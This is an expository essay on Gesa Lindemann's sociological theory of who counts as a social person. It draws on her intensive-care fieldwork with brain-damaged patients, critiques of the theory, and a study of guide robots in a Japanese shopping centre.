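# Gesa Lindemann's theory of the borders of the social world and the social status of robots

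## Who counts as a social actor: the question and earlier answers

Gesa Lindemann is a German sociologist who studies how societies decide which beings count as social persons. A social person, or social actor, is a being whose expectations others have to reckon with, such as a colleague. Societies have disagreed about whether animals, gods, the dead, patients with severe brain damage and, more recently, robots are social actors, and people within one society may also be unsure. Lindemann explains how a society draws the line in such cases, without trying to prove where it ought to be.

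Lindemann developed the theory in *Die Grenzen des Sozialen* (2002; "The borders of the social"), a book about how life and death are defined in intensive care. She had finished a research project of the same name in 2000, and she has been professor of sociology at Oldenburg since 2007, according to the university's profile, *Gesa Lindemann*. Greve (2020), in *Sozialkonstruktivismus und Funktionalismus*, a review of her later theory of modern society, notes that her earlier books already dealt with the problem of who can be a legitimate actor at all. In her fullest statement in English, the article *The Analysis of the Borders of the Social World* (2005), Lindemann explains that she writes "border" where others write "boundary" because the division between acknowledged persons and everything else has a political side.

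### The human default

Most sociologists assume that social actors are living human beings. Max Weber looked for social forms in human relationships, George Herbert Mead in the symbols that people develop together, and Talcott Parsons in systems of human action. Sociologists have rarely felt a need to defend this restriction, but Alan Wolfe stated it openly in 1993, when he called for "a distinct science for a distinct species".

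This view has much in its favour. It correctly describes modern democracies, where only living humans are persons in a way that everybody has to recognise. It also limits sociology's field of study, which could otherwise include anything, and Lindemann accepts that anyone who drops the restriction to humans must replace it. Nor did the classic authors have a rigid picture of human nature. In *Das Soziale von seinen Grenzen her denken*, a 2009 collection of essays, Lindemann points out that thinkers as different as Marx and Parsons treated human drives and needs as indefinite until life in society shapes them. They left open what a human being is, but still assumed that only humans can be social persons.

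Lindemann objects on methodological grounds that sociologists cannot study an assumption they share with the people they observe. For example, a dog's owner may treat it as a person. The dog's personhood depends entirely on the owner, who is a person in his or her own right, and the neighbours need not accept it. Modern society therefore has a border that the dog cannot cross. A sociologist who decided beforehand that dogs are not actors will never see that people maintain this border and might draw it differently elsewhere.

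Thomas Luckmann had raised the issue a generation earlier in *On the boundaries of the social world* (Luckmann, 1970). He observed that common sense and the main traditions of Western philosophy agree that social reality consists of human affairs, and that social scientists had examined this conviction with less detachment than more obviously culture-bound ones. He considered it ethnocentric. Anthropologists had described societies in which plants, animals or the dead count as social actors. Lindemann adds gods, spirits, demons, angels and even technical artefacts, using evidence that Luckmann and the legal theorist Hans Kelsen had assembled. She concludes that restricting social actors to living humans is peculiar to modern society, which she says took shape around the second half of the eighteenth century.

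In those other societies, the belief that spirits take part determines whose wishes people must take into account, and a sociologist who treats it only as an error will not understand how such a society works. A defender of the default could answer that there, too, only the living acted and they merely believed that spirits took part. But the defender would still be conceding that the belief has this effect, which is most of what Luckmann needs.

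Luckmann wanted a starting point that did not tacitly assume the human being, and he found it in the philosophy of Edmund Husserl. Husserl investigated how anything comes to appear to a consciousness as an object, and he was careful not to equate that consciousness with the human mind studied by psychologists. One can then ask, without mentioning any species, how a consciousness comes to take something it meets for another subject. Lindemann admires how radical this approach is, but she rejects its foundation because its "transcendental" claims concern the conditions of any experience, so no fieldwork could count against them. She wants even the most basic concepts of an empirical science to be open to challenge. She also doubts that someone who starts from a single consciousness can adequately explain the other "I", without which there is nothing social to study.

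The objection about fieldwork is weaker than it first looks, because Lindemann grants that data cannot falsify any basic theory of the social, including her own. The theory determines what the researcher records as data, so someone who looks for actions finds a world made of actions. She proposes instead that findings can "irritate" a theory and force its author to make it more precise. This is a real advantage over Luckmann only if it happens in practice, as it did when her hospital fieldwork made her revise the two-party model she had started with.

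### Things that make a difference

Another challenge to the human default came from people who studied modern laboratories. Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, the leading figures of actor-network theory, argued that nobody can understand scientific research by looking at the scientists alone. In Latour's later formulation, an actor is anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. The test is whether it changes what some other agent does and whether some trial would reveal that difference. Speed bumps and hammers both pass. Latour holds that things can allow, encourage, hinder or forbid an action, and he places these among many degrees of influence between fully causing the action and being a mere backdrop to it. He does not claim that a hammer decides to hit the nail or causes the carpenter to do so.

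His best argument is that things make social relations durable. Relations that rest only on face-to-face dealings decay quickly. Baboons have to keep repairing their social order through grooming and manoeuvre, since they have almost nothing else to hold it together. Human hierarchies survive even while the powerful are asleep, which Latour attributes to things such as walls, files, locks and uniforms. A barbed-wire fence keeps sheep in a field more reliably than a barking dog does. On this view, sociologists who explain lasting inequality by the force of "society" leave out most of what makes it last.

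Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to this idea in 1992. They argued that only scientists can say what a scallop or a microbe does, so a sociologist who admits such things as agents must take the scientists' word for it and can no longer stay neutral when scientists disagree. In *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) replied to the accusation that their papers on scallops and door closers had brought back naturalism and technical determinism. Lindemann (2010) quotes their methodological argument at length in *On Latour's social theory and theory of society*. They argued that an observer who follows a scientific controversy should not settle in advance which participants have intentions and which merely behave, and should trace "a multiplicity of little local divides" where others assume one great divide. They added that the answers to the question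 of who draws these little divides lie "mainly in the hands of scientists and engineers".

Lindemann builds her criticism on that last remark. She calls the early laboratory study by Latour and Steve Woolgar a milestone. In her reading, it combines Émile Durkheim's observation that human-made things constrain people, as a road network steers migration and trade, with ideas from ethnomethodology, the study of how people produce social order in concrete situations. She objects to the choice of whom to follow. Latour and Callon never explain how they know that the scientists and engineers are actors. They presuppose it because these are human beings, and a scallop then becomes an actor if those human beings treat it as one. *Thinking the social from the perspectives of its borders* (Lindemann, 2012), a short English summary of her position, describes the non-humans in Latour's work as assistants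 that give the social order a solidity people could not create on their own. Despite the approach's talk of symmetry, she judges it less radical than Luckmann's.

This objection seems right about the 1992 reply. It is less convincing against the test of making a difference, because a speed bump slows traffic whatever any engineer thinks of its status. The disagreement there is about the word "actor". A driver brakes for the bump without wondering what it expects of her. Lindemann would say that the bump has efficacy but lacks agency in the strong sense. Latour's criterion is too broad to be useful for her purposes. In an intensive care unit, the ventilator and the patient both make a difference to what the nurse does, and the criterion gives no way to ask whether the patient also expects something of her.

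Lindemann also has a political objection to Latour's later proposal to bring non-humans into political representation. He wanted one power to admit candidates generously to the "collective", his term for a community of people and things, and another to decide whether they fit in with its existing members. Lindemann replies that such openness towards things makes membership conditional for people. Nobody would belong by right, experts would rule on admission, and refugees trying to reach Europe would be mere proposals awaiting a decision. This is a hostile reading, since Latour intends every exclusion to be provisional, as she acknowledges. But it shows that she does not reject the modern border. She treats it as a historical product, and she also regards universal human rights as an achievement worth keeping.

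### Ego, Alter and the two steps of interpretation

Lindemann wants a criterion of the social to replace "human" and "makes a difference". It should exclude no kind of being from the start, direct the observer to encounters with beings whose social status is in doubt, and be open to challenge by findings. She derives it from a point on which Georg Simmel, Weber, Mead, Parsons and Niklas Luhmann agree despite their differences. They all begin with two parties and an order that arises between them, which neither could produce alone.

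In a social relation between two beings, Ego and Alter, Ego perceives its surroundings, acts in light of what it perceives, and can tell its perceiving from its acting. Ego takes Alter to be a self that does the same, and notices that it appears in Alter's surroundings as a self that is watching Alter. The same holds in reverse for Alter. In such a relation, Ego responds both to what Alter does and to what it thinks Alter expects of it. Lindemann calls these expected expectations "expectation-expectations" in English, and she speaks of a social phenomenon wherever she finds evidence of them between at least two beings.

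When two people, Ego and Alter, reach a narrow doorway at the same moment, Ego would like to do what Alter expects, but Alter is waiting to see what Ego expects. Ego cannot be certain what Alter will do, or what Ego itself will do, since its next move depends on its reading of Alter. Parsons named this predicament double contingency. It differs from uncertainty about the weather, because the weather does not depend on what people expect of it. Luhmann made double contingency the point from which communication and social systems start, because the parties need some way to arrive at trust.

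The description does not require Ego or Alter to be human, but it does require Ego to interpret. Ego cannot observe Alter's expectations directly, so it has to infer from gestures and speech what Alter wants or assumes. Sociologists have written a great deal about how people do this. Lindemann distinguishes this inference from a step that must come first, in which Ego decides whether the body in front of it is a social person, one whose movements express expectations at all. The rest of her theory depends on this distinction.

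The first step is easy to miss. When two healthy adults meet, both have taken it before either could say so, and a theorist who equates social persons with living humans has no hard cases to consider. Philosophers who ask how one mind understands another also skip it. Some hold that people apply a theory of how minds work, others that they imagine themselves in the other's place. James Bohman objects to both that understanding is a practice between an I and a you, who correct each other's interpretations. Lindemann finds Bohman's account close to her own, but it too takes the standing of the you for granted.

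Historical animal trials illustrate the first step. From the end of the thirteenth century to the beginning of the eighteenth, European courts tried animals under criminal law. Drawing on histories by Berkenhoff (1937) and Evans (1906), Lindemann reports that these trials did not differ from trials of people, and that some official documents record a confession. In her example, a judge could accept a dog's admission that it had murdered a child. To interpret the dog's behavior as a confession, the judge had to assume that the dog had understood the question and knew that the court expected the truth. Lindemann infers that the judge, an educated man, experienced himself as someone the dog was interpreting in turn.

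The documents cannot establish that much. A clerk may have written "confessed" because the procedure called for such an entry, much as a lawyer today treats a company as a person without crediting it with feelings. Even so, the court addressed the animal as an accused who could answer for a deed, and a modern court would not. Lindemann finds the trials intelligible. The judges relied on familiar ideas of individual responsibility and truthful testimony, but applied them to a different range of beings than a modern court would. She regards the proceedings as part of the rationalisation of European law.

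The two-party theory cannot explain the difference between the judge and the modern dog owner. In terms of Ego and Alter, they are doing the same thing, since each takes a dog to have expectations. But the owner can stop at any time and nobody else has to follow their example, while the judge spoke for a court whose verdict others had to respect. Lindemann came to look outside the pair, to a third actor, after watching hospital staff try to decide whether a patient's blink was an answer.

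## Why a third party decides: the study of brain-damaged patients

Lindemann chose hospitals because their staff have to take the first step of interpretation openly, with patients whose condition leaves the answer in doubt. Her fieldwork lasted about two years, from 1997 to 1999. She spent two months in a neurological intensive care unit and two in a neurosurgical one, at least five days a week for about eight hours a day. She observed two organ removals, attended several medical conferences and interviewed 30 experts about brain death and the vegetative state, in which a patient is unaware of self and surroundings. She also spent five days in a neurological rehabilitation unit for children and teenagers. Most of what she reports about patients who may or may not be answering a question comes from this stay, her shortest, and from interviews and the unit's records.

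Lindemann needed to start from people whose status was not in doubt. She picked the doctors, nurses and therapists because they talked to one another, and then watched how they dealt with the patients. They distinguished the living from the dead, and patients who could use a simple sign for yes or no from those who could not. Her 2005 article is about the second distinction.

### From a blink to an answer

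Most patients in the rehabilitation unit were slowly emerging from a vegetative state. The staff first looked for signs that a patient noticed anything. If a patient turned her head or eyes towards a clap, they inferred that she expected something to happen there, whereas a twitch could be a reflex. Patients also had to relearn how to coordinate perceiving and acting. Feeding a patient five small spoonfuls of mashed banana could take more than half an hour. The staff waited until after this stage to ask whether a patient understood questions.

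Since these patients could not yet speak, the staff looked for a gesture that could serve as an answer, which they called a yes/no code. Nobody knew beforehand whether a patient might raise an eyebrow, move his eyes or make some other movement. Even this simple code requires a patient to realise that the sounds she hears are a question and that the person asking expects a reply, so she responds to that expectation and not just to a noise. This was the simplest case of expected expectations that Lindemann could observe.

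The staff accepted a movement as an answer only if it met several conditions. The patient had to make a similar movement each time, which ruled out anyone whose muscles were too cramped to control. The movement had to follow the question within seconds and make at least rough sense as a reply. This had to continue for days or weeks, and several members of staff had to see it. According to one therapist, a nurse and two therapists might at first each believe in a different signal, then settle on one at a team meeting because no patient could manage three codes at once. They might hang a note above the bed showing which movement meant yes and which meant no.

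### Vera and Marcus

Vera was thirteen. She had nearly drowned, and the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. She stayed in the unit for six months, and Lindemann observed her last days there. The team discussed each patient about every six weeks and kept a record. According to the first record, Vera answered simple questions almost adequately by closing her eyes for yes, but only when she was calm. In the second, the team described a partly adequate code that seemed to be improving, and planned control questions to make it more stable. By the third, Vera was shouting less and smiling more often at fitting moments, and the team recorded her mother's estimate that the code was about 80% comprehensible. In the fourth, the team wrote that it had not been able to confirm an adequate code, although Vera had sometimes closed her eyes for yes.

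As the therapists learned how Vera showed her feelings and what caused her pain, they came to doubt that she had ever used a consistent code. Closeness to a patient therefore does not always lead people to read more into her movements, although it could explain the mother's view. One therapist had noticed that Vera often closed her eyes slowly, even when nobody had asked her anything, so the movement might be a delayed blink. The therapist also asked her opposite questions, such as whether she liked the music and then whether she disliked it, and found her responses inconsistent. Even in Vera's best phase, an apparent yes had taken three to five seconds, which the therapist considered too slow. Lindemann doubts that anyone counted, but the limit was clearly a matter of seconds, not minutes.

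Therapists who had believed in the code finally agreed with their more sceptical colleagues. Vera's mother did not, and the staff stopped treating her as a credible observer. A therapist who held out alone for too long would have run the same risk. Lindemann neither interviewed the mother nor saw her with her daughter, and she draws no conclusion about which side was right. She uses the staff's description of the mother as evidence of the rule they followed, which was to interpret a patient's behaviour only in ways they expected another observer could confirm.

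Marcus, also thirteen, had brain damage from a lightning strike. The staff had accepted him as a reliable user of the code before Lindemann arrived. In one session a music therapist offered him a choice between working with bass sticks and listening to a CD while she read him an imaginary journey from a book. A blink meant yes, and he blinked at both offers. She repeated them more insistently and he again blinked at both, but she had the impression he preferred the CD. She asked whether that was what he wanted, and he blinked. Afterwards she admitted that she might have misread him, but said he usually let her know when she was wrong, for example by tensing up. In a physiotherapy session Marcus screwed up his eyes. The therapist asked whether the light was blinding him, switched on a dimmer lamp and asked whether that was better. He raised his eyebrows, and she took this as a yes.

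Marcus's responses also left room for doubt. He said yes to both alternatives, and he used his eyelids in one session and his eyebrows in another. His case is not exactly like Vera's, since a boy can want two things at once but can hardly like and dislike the same music. Still, the therapist treated his unclear response as an unclear answer and asked again, whereas Vera's unclear responses led the staff to wonder whether she was answering at all. Once the staff had taken the first step of interpretation with Marcus, they only had to work out what he meant, and he could confirm or reject their guesses. Without a code, they could not check their guesses this way. A therapist explained that an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can show that the brain has processed a light or a sound, but not whether the patient recognises an object for what it is.

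### From two parties to three

Lindemann rejects using the two-party model to describe Vera's case as several separate pairs, such as Vera and a therapist, and that therapist and a colleague, because what happens in one pair decides what can happen in the other. Even when alone with Vera, a therapist looks at her closing eyes and considers what a colleague would see in them.

In an ordinary pair, Ego assumes that Alter has expectations. The therapist in the unit also has to consider what her colleagues expect of her. If they regard the patient's gesture as an answer, they expect her to treat the patient as someone who expects things of her. If they do not, they expect her to stop. She therefore attributes expectations to the patient only insofar as she feels that a third actor, present or not, expects her to. Lindemann concludes that the first step of interpretation needs three parties, but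 that two are enough afterward, as with Marcus and his music therapist. She calls this the "constitutive function" of the third actor, meaning that the third makes the relation between Ego and Alter possible.

This leads Lindemann to the concept of a legitimate person, a being that Ego must treat as a person because third actors expect it, whatever Ego prefers. She takes the word "legitimate" from Weber, who used it for a social order that people regard as binding. If a patient's status depended on one therapist alone, the therapist could withdraw it at will, and the patient could hardly object. The dog in the previous section is in this position with its owner. Third actors remove that discretion and give the patient a little power, because her "no" now counts against the therapist's interpretation of her.

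Lindemann adds in a note that unconscious people are also social persons, in an indirect way. Doctors treat them because they are persons, although in most dealings with them nobody expects them to respond. Vera therefore remained a person and a patient with a claim to care, whatever the staff thought of her blinks. Her case is good evidence of how third actors decide whether someone takes part in social life here and now, but less direct evidence of how modern society decides who is a person at all, since any living human being qualifies. The line between living and dead patients matters more for that question.

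### The third in other theories

Sociologists had written about third parties long before Lindemann, but they usually described a third joining an existing pair. Simmel defined the basic forms of social life in terms of an I and a You, and only then asked what changes when a third person arrives. The third can mediate, judge, form a coalition with one side, or profit from a quarrel between the other two, but Simmel did not think the two needed a third to be social.

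Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann gave the third a larger role in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). They imagined two people who develop routines together, know how these arose and can still change them. The couple's children find the routines already in place and experience them as facts, and so the routines become institutions. Lindemann calls this the "emergence function" of the third. Greve, in *Die Triade als Basiskonstellation des Sozialen* ("The triad as the basic constellation of the social"), doubts that this works, because children who merely observe the routines do not make them more objective for the parents, and children who join in can help to change them. In any case, the two founders already recognise each other as persons, which is the step Lindemann wants to explain.

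Mead's theory has no separate third party. In it, a gesture becomes a shared symbol because members of the same species respond to it in the same way. Vera belonged to the same species as her therapists, but they still could not agree that her gesture was a symbol. The answer depended on how fast and how consistently she responded. A follower of Mead could answer that brain damage had made her biologically less similar to the therapists. Lindemann replies that someone would then have to decide how much similarity is enough, and that this decision again involves a third actor.

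Lindemann (2021) makes the same argument against Jürgen Habermas in *Approaches to the World*, a later statement of her general theory. Habermas used a neutral third party to explain how norms become valid for everyone, but he thought that a speaker and a listener could establish the rules for using symbols between themselves. Lindemann argues that they need a third party for this too. Ego has to interpret a movement as a symbol before it can mean anything to Ego, and does so in anticipation of criticism from others.

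The idea that the third is basic has other supporters, notably the sociologist Joachim Fischer. According to the review *Dritte, mikrosoziologisch*, his main arguments draw on language and socialisation, among other things. The idea remains a minority view. A conference paper published in 2006, *Die Figur "des/ der Dritten" in der Sozialtheorie von Hartmut Esser*, noted that it seems to contradict every theory that takes two parties as the minimum. Esser's own theory introduces the third later, chiefly to explain power and exchange, although the paper also found hints in his work that the third has a more fundamental role.

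### Does agreement create a person?

The staff's agreement might create a social person, or it might only be a way of checking evidence about someone already there. Greve separates three things that a third actor could make possible: that the patient is an actor, that someone else can regard her as one, and that someone else can do so without being arbitrary. He thinks Lindemann's argument concerns only the third. Explaining when people ascribe agency does not settle whether the agency exists, unless ascribing it creates it.

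The staff's behaviour supports Greve. Control questions make sense only if there is something to find out. One therapist admitted to Lindemann that the conditions might be too strict. Patients sometimes need ten times as long to react as the staff do, and a response to a piece of music might come five minutes later. The therapist found it hard to wait that long, partly because a colleague who looked in would see two people just sitting there. Sessions lasted only 30 to 60 minutes. Lindemann infers that many patients may be able to take part in a relation of expected expectations but "remain undetected". An ability can remain undetected only if it exists, so a patient's ability to understand a question does not depend on whether the staff agree that the patient has it.

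But agreement does give the patient a standing. An eye movement means "no" only within a practice of asking and answering, just as pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only where people play chess. Once the team has adopted a code, every member has to treat the movement as an answer. Before that, a patient may have been trying to answer for weeks without anyone being obliged to respond. Third actors give her this standing, relying on evidence of her abilities. Lindemann's theory accounts convincingly for this standing, but her statement that a third party determines whether Vera "actually exists as a social person at all" is easy to misunderstand. Elsewhere she is more careful and makes claims only about how other people interpreted Vera's gestures, not about what the gestures meant.

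### Who certifies the third?

Greve's central objection is that the theory presupposes what it is meant to explain. Suppose a therapist can recognise a patient as an actor only with the help of a colleague. The therapist must then already have recognised the colleague, which by the same theory required a fourth person, whose recognition required a fifth. Either the series never ends, or the therapist and the colleague recognise each other as actors, in which case each must already have the ability to recognise others that the theory was supposed to derive. Greve points out that Luckmann had noticed a similar regress in his own theory of action. Greve concludes that the ability to act cannot come from social recognition, because only beings that can already act can recognise anyone. In his 2020 review, he raised the regress again about legitimacy, arguing that a third actor who decides who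 is legitimate must first be legitimate.

*Approaches to the World* contains material for a reply. In it, Lindemann thanks Greve for his criticism of the chapter's section on the social dimension. She now starts from a relation of three, rather than from separate individuals who meet and then build an order. She also holds that people always live in some historical order whose borders are already drawn. On this view, nobody ever had to certify a first person. The therapists were already recognised as persons when they came to the hospital, having grown up among others who were recognised in the same way, much as speakers of a language learn it from earlier speakers.

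This makes the regress harmless as long as the question is how an existing society admits or rejects a doubtful case. It does not explain how persons first came to exist, and on that question Greve seems to be right that some ability to act must come before recognition. The hospital study cannot show that two beings without any third would be unable to treat each other as persons, because all the relationships Lindemann observed took place within an established society.

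### Choosing the first actors

Lindemann's choice of the hospital staff as her first actors is open to the complaint she had made about Latour and Callon's choice of scientists and engineers. She does justify it by pointing out that the staff used language with one another. She cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that linguistic symbols connect two parties who each expect the other to have intentions. This criterion is better than an unexplained preference for humans because it does not mention any species and critics can dispute it. But to apply it, Lindemann had to hear the nurses' speech as the speech of beings with expectations, and so had already taken the first step of interpretation as any other member of her society would.

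Because Lindemann relied on the staff to show her where the border ran, she also missed the patients who were too slow for them, as she acknowledges. She makes a broader concession in her 2014 book *Weltzugänge*, the German original of *Approaches to the World*. In a passage that Greve quotes, she grants that her theory repeats the "blind spot" of modernity. Its examples are arranged as if only humans, and not spirits, ants, baboons or gods, produced complex cultures based on language. She considers it a merit of the theory that it at least allows her to notice this.

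Greve instead argues that if this were only a modern blind spot, there should be older testimony from non-human beings about how they experienced the world, and there is none. He takes this as a sign that human abilities sustain social life everywhere. The missing testimony counts against the idea that spirits and baboons are equal candidates for authorship of a culture. It matters less for Lindemann's main question, whom people have to recognise, because human records of what the spirits demanded are good evidence of that. Her language criterion caused little trouble in the hospital, where everyone who talked was a person by any standard, but it would not settle whether machines that talk are persons.

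## Robots in a shopping centre: what Lindemann and Matsuzaki found

Engineers build social robots to deal with people in everyday settings, for example to greet customers and show them to a shop. Lindemann and her colleague Hironori Matsuzaki set out to study how third actors define the status of such machines, much as the rehabilitation team had defined Vera's. Lindemann and Matsuzaki (2014) explain in *Constructing the Robot’s Position in Time and Space* that they turned instead to a seemingly more basic problem facing the engineers they observed, which was how a robot can tell where it is. The two sociologists had more or less taken for granted that social actors have a place in space and time.

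### Plessner and the living body

Lindemann's theory draws on Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher and sociologist who in 1928 tried to explain how living things differ from lifeless ones. Unlike a stone, which only has edges, a living thing maintains its own boundary, which both closes it off from its surroundings and lets it make contact with them. Plessner called this "positionality". Some living things also feel their own states, such as hunger or pain, perceive their surroundings and act accordingly. Lindemann and Matsuzaki call a being that brings these together a self.

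A person can also see herself from other people's positions. Someone in pain, for example, can picture how she looks to the nurse and guess what the nurse expects of her. Plessner called this ability "ex-centric positionality", because a being that has it is not wholly absorbed in its own centre. Expected expectations require this ability. The definition is not limited to any species, so a robot could in principle meet it.

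We can say where a table is only by relating it to something else, such as the window or the wall. A satellite navigation system locates tables, rats and people in this way. But a person in pain knows that it hurts "here" and "now" without measuring anything. The philosopher Hermann Schmitz called this an absolute location. Lindemann and Matsuzaki speak of self-positioning and hold that directions such as left, right, in front and behind start from it.

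### How the robots found their way

Matsuzaki spent 14 months observing robotics laboratories in Europe and Japan in 2011 and 2012. He interviewed about 30 experts, including engineers, lawyers and people from the robot industry, and about ten lay users. The 2014 paper relies mainly on trials in November and December 2012, when a Japanese research institute tested guide robots for elderly customers in a two-storey shopping centre. One robot was a black box on wheels with two arms and two large cameras on its head. Some people found it ugly and compared its face to that of a praying mantis.

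The engineers had planned a short scene. A customer would walk into the entrance area, and the robot would recognise her face, come up to her, ask what she wanted to buy and lead her to a bookshop or a clothing shop. Two elderly women from a temporary employment agency, called Sakai and Takagi in the paper, played the customers. Each run lasted 20 minutes at most, but the team often needed several hours to prepare it.

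Before a run, the engineers placed the robot on a fixed spot called point zero, and the software calculated every later position from there. It recorded the robot's place on a floor plan as two coordinates, x and y, and its direction as an angle, θ. Sensors counted the turns of the wheels to measure how far the robot had travelled. Errors in these measurements build up, so the robot also measured its distance from nearby objects with infrared sensors and made a second map. The two maps had to match approximately. If they did not, the robot got stuck and signalled for help, and an engineer typed in its location.

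The software refined its estimate of the robot's position with a particle filter. It worked with between 100 and several hundred guesses, called particles, each a possible position such as 1.2 metres from a wall and at a right angle to it. As the robot moved, the software compared the particles with new sensor readings and drew a new set, favouring the more likely ones. It then took the average as the robot's position. On the engineers' screen, the particles appeared as a patch of dots that followed the robot with a short delay. Lindemann and Matsuzaki call this recursive calculation, because each calculation uses the result of the previous one.

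The robot also had to find the customer. Laser devices in the corners of the entrance area tracked everyone there without identifying them, while a camera matched faces to stored pictures. Computers in a control room combined the two and sent the result to the robot. One day, after more than six hours of work, the tracks of people around the robot vanished from the screens. The team leader, Kuwata, checked the system and exclaimed, "It's working, but it's not working." Another robot running the same program was receiving the data. After about half an hour, Kuwata found that the clock of the computer handling the laser data was several seconds behind the robot's, so the robot had been discarding all its data on people as out of date.

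Lindemann and Matsuzaki think this was more than a bug. Clock time puts events in a fixed order of earlier and later. If one event came a day before another in 1913, that order is the same today. But whether an event is past, present or future changes, because what lies in the future now will later be past. They argue that the robot had only clock time. Data stamped 13:45:44 did not count at 13:45:46, even if they were arriving at that moment, so nothing counted as present for the robot.

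The bug is weak evidence for this. Suppose a taxi dispatcher works from a screen that hides every message more than a second old. If the clocks disagree, the dispatcher will also lose track of the taxis, but nobody would doubt that the dispatcher has a present. A dispatcher might find the empty screen odd and phone the drivers, whereas the robot had no other way to check. Better engineering could reduce this difference.

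### "On your right"

Kuwata told the two women where the robot would take them, beginning with "On your right, there is a narrow corridor," and asked them to walk a little way behind it. While the team was photographing Sakai's face, an engineer showed her where to stand by pointing to the spot. Nobody needed coordinates for any of this. Lindemann and Matsuzaki point out that "on your right" makes sense only for a body that has its own "here" and faces a particular direction. Kuwata also had to put himself in Sakai's position, because his right was not necessarily hers. They conclude that these robots operated in a space without centres and a time without a present, and could not take the position of another.

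But a machine can calculate which side is another person's right. Let the customer face in direction θ, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis, and let the corridor lie at a distance dx from her along the x-axis and dy along the y-axis. The software computes −dx sin θ + dy cos θ. The corridor is on her left if the result is positive and on her right if it is negative. A robot with this formula and a good estimate of θ could give correct directions to anyone in the building.

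Lindemann and Matsuzaki could answer that the formula produces the right words without the experience people ordinarily rely on to find them. That is fair, but it changes the question. "Taking another's position" can mean using information about where things are in relation to someone else, which a machine can do. It can also mean that a being with a "here" of its own imagines another "here". Only the second meaning supports their conclusion, and one cannot tell from correct directions whether it applies.

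### Lay users and engineers

Lindemann and Matsuzaki describe a "twofold reality" in which lay people occasionally treat a social robot as a social actor. Engineers regard it as a technical system and never call it a social actor, "at least among themselves".

The paper contains little evidence about lay people. Lindemann and Matsuzaki mention scenes in which lay people responded to the robots in this way, but do not present them. The closest evidence is an interview that they print to show how hard spoken Japanese is to translate. A lay participant, Fujita, had told the robot "Utopia", the name of the bookshop, and was delighted when it promptly repeated the name. Fujita wondered whether a robot could really understand words. In these trials a human operator in the control room helped with speech recognition and triggered the robot's replies, so it may have been the operator who understood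 Fujita.

The claim about engineers is easier to check. For *More Than Machines?* (2021), Voss interviewed eight roboticists at a German technical university and found that most of them regularly spoke of their robots as if they were alive. One robot had "heat stroke" when its cooling failed. Another supposedly liked certain lamps that its software should have ignored. One laboratory kept broken machines on a shelf labelled as a cemetery. Several roboticists called the robot a member of the team, and one insisted that this was a fact. They also quickly switched back to speaking of robots as machines. One described the robot as a research companion, then immediately said that this went too far and that it was a tool.

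"Never" is therefore too strong as a general claim about how engineers talk. It may still be true of the Japanese team, since Matsuzaki watched them at work, whereas Voss relied on interviews. Besides, engineers can call a robot lively or stubborn without taking its expectations into account. The roboticists repaired newer machines with parts from those on the cemetery shelf, and they did not seem to think they owed the old ones anything.

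One of Voss's interviewees habitually called the robot "he" and had to change every "he" to "it" before publishing. Voss thinks this was because colleagues would have considered "he" unprofessional. This fits Lindemann's original theory better than anything in the shopping-centre paper. The roboticist was free to say "he" in private, but colleagues, as absent third actors, decided what was acceptable in print.

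### Can engineering data show that a robot has no "here"?

The robots of 2012 depended heavily on people. Their behaviour followed a pre-written flowchart, which included one greeting for registered customers and another for strangers. Once the robot had approached a customer and started the conversation, an operator took over steering it and prompted its speech. The robot could not reliably tell the Japanese word for a clothing shop, *fukuya*, from the word for a bookshop, *honya*, and it once led Sakai to the wrong shop. Kuwata had asked the women to follow it regardless, because the trials were also rehearsals for a presentation to reviewers and the press. Lindemann and Matsuzaki compare Kuwata to a theatre director.

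Robots have since become much more capable. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the body. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots passed a test of everyday skills within months. Its designer had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the robots did both with cameras alone. They learned from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person operated them remotely, so nobody had to program the task line by line.

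These advances have made part of the 2014 paper out of date. Lindemann and Matsuzaki saw two ways forward. Engineers could find a radically new method and build machines that position themselves as living bodies do, or they could track every person and object in a building closely enough for calculation to suffice, which would require constant surveillance. Robots have since come a long way by learning from demonstrations, without positioning themselves as living bodies do and, in tasks like these, without such surveillance.

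This does not affect the claim about lived experience, since even a robot that finds its way through a crowded shop may have no "here". But the 2012 data could not establish that the robot lacked one. The data describe how the software computed a position, and describing a mechanism does not settle whether experience accompanies it. Biologists similarly explain that some animals find their way home by keeping a running estimate of their position based on distance and turns, which does not prove that the animals feel nothing. To conclude that a robot lacks a "here", one needs a further premise, for example that only living bodies have one. The reasons for such a premise come from Plessner's philosophy, not from the shopping centre data.

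Lindemann and Matsuzaki's method of analysis adds to the difficulty. They coded their notes with concepts from Plessner's theory, including the difference between the space of things and the space of living bodies. They call this a heretical departure from the usual practice of developing codes from the data, and warn that it can produce findings that exist only because of the theory. Stating their assumptions lets readers see this risk, but does not tell them what the researchers would have had to observe to decide that a robot did position itself.

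The argument is also in tension with Lindemann's earlier work, in which she counted gods, spirits and angels as social actors in some societies. If people can recognise an angel as a person, they do not first need to find a living body that feels pain. Lindemann could say that believers ascribe a "here" and "now" to the angel, who visits them and listens. But then a society could ascribe the same to a robot, and it would no longer matter how the software found the robot's position. Self-positioning may be necessary for taking part in a relation of expected expectations, but it cannot be necessary for others to recognise a being as a person, which was Lindemann and Matsuzaki's original question.

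### Agency in degrees

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and action", 2002), the German sociologists of technology Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer ask instead whether it still makes sense to reserve the word "action" for the intended behaviour of conscious human beings, now that software and mobile robots do so many things for people. Voss explains that they distinguish three levels of agency. At the lowest, agency just means having an effect. At the next, it means being able to act differently, and it involves intentions only at the third.

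Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, developed this into a scale of five levels for technical objects: passive, semi-active, re-active, pro-active and co-operative. For example, a simple mechanical brake becomes a little more active when it gets a motor, and re-active when engineers connect it to an instrument that measures the result. The brakes of a high-speed train are pro-active because they monitor conditions inside and outside the train and start by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also exchange signals, they form a co-operative system. Rammert puts mobile robots on this top level. He thinks mechanical terms are enough at the lower levels and that talk of agency adds nothing there, whereas actor-network theory counts even a speed bump as an actor.

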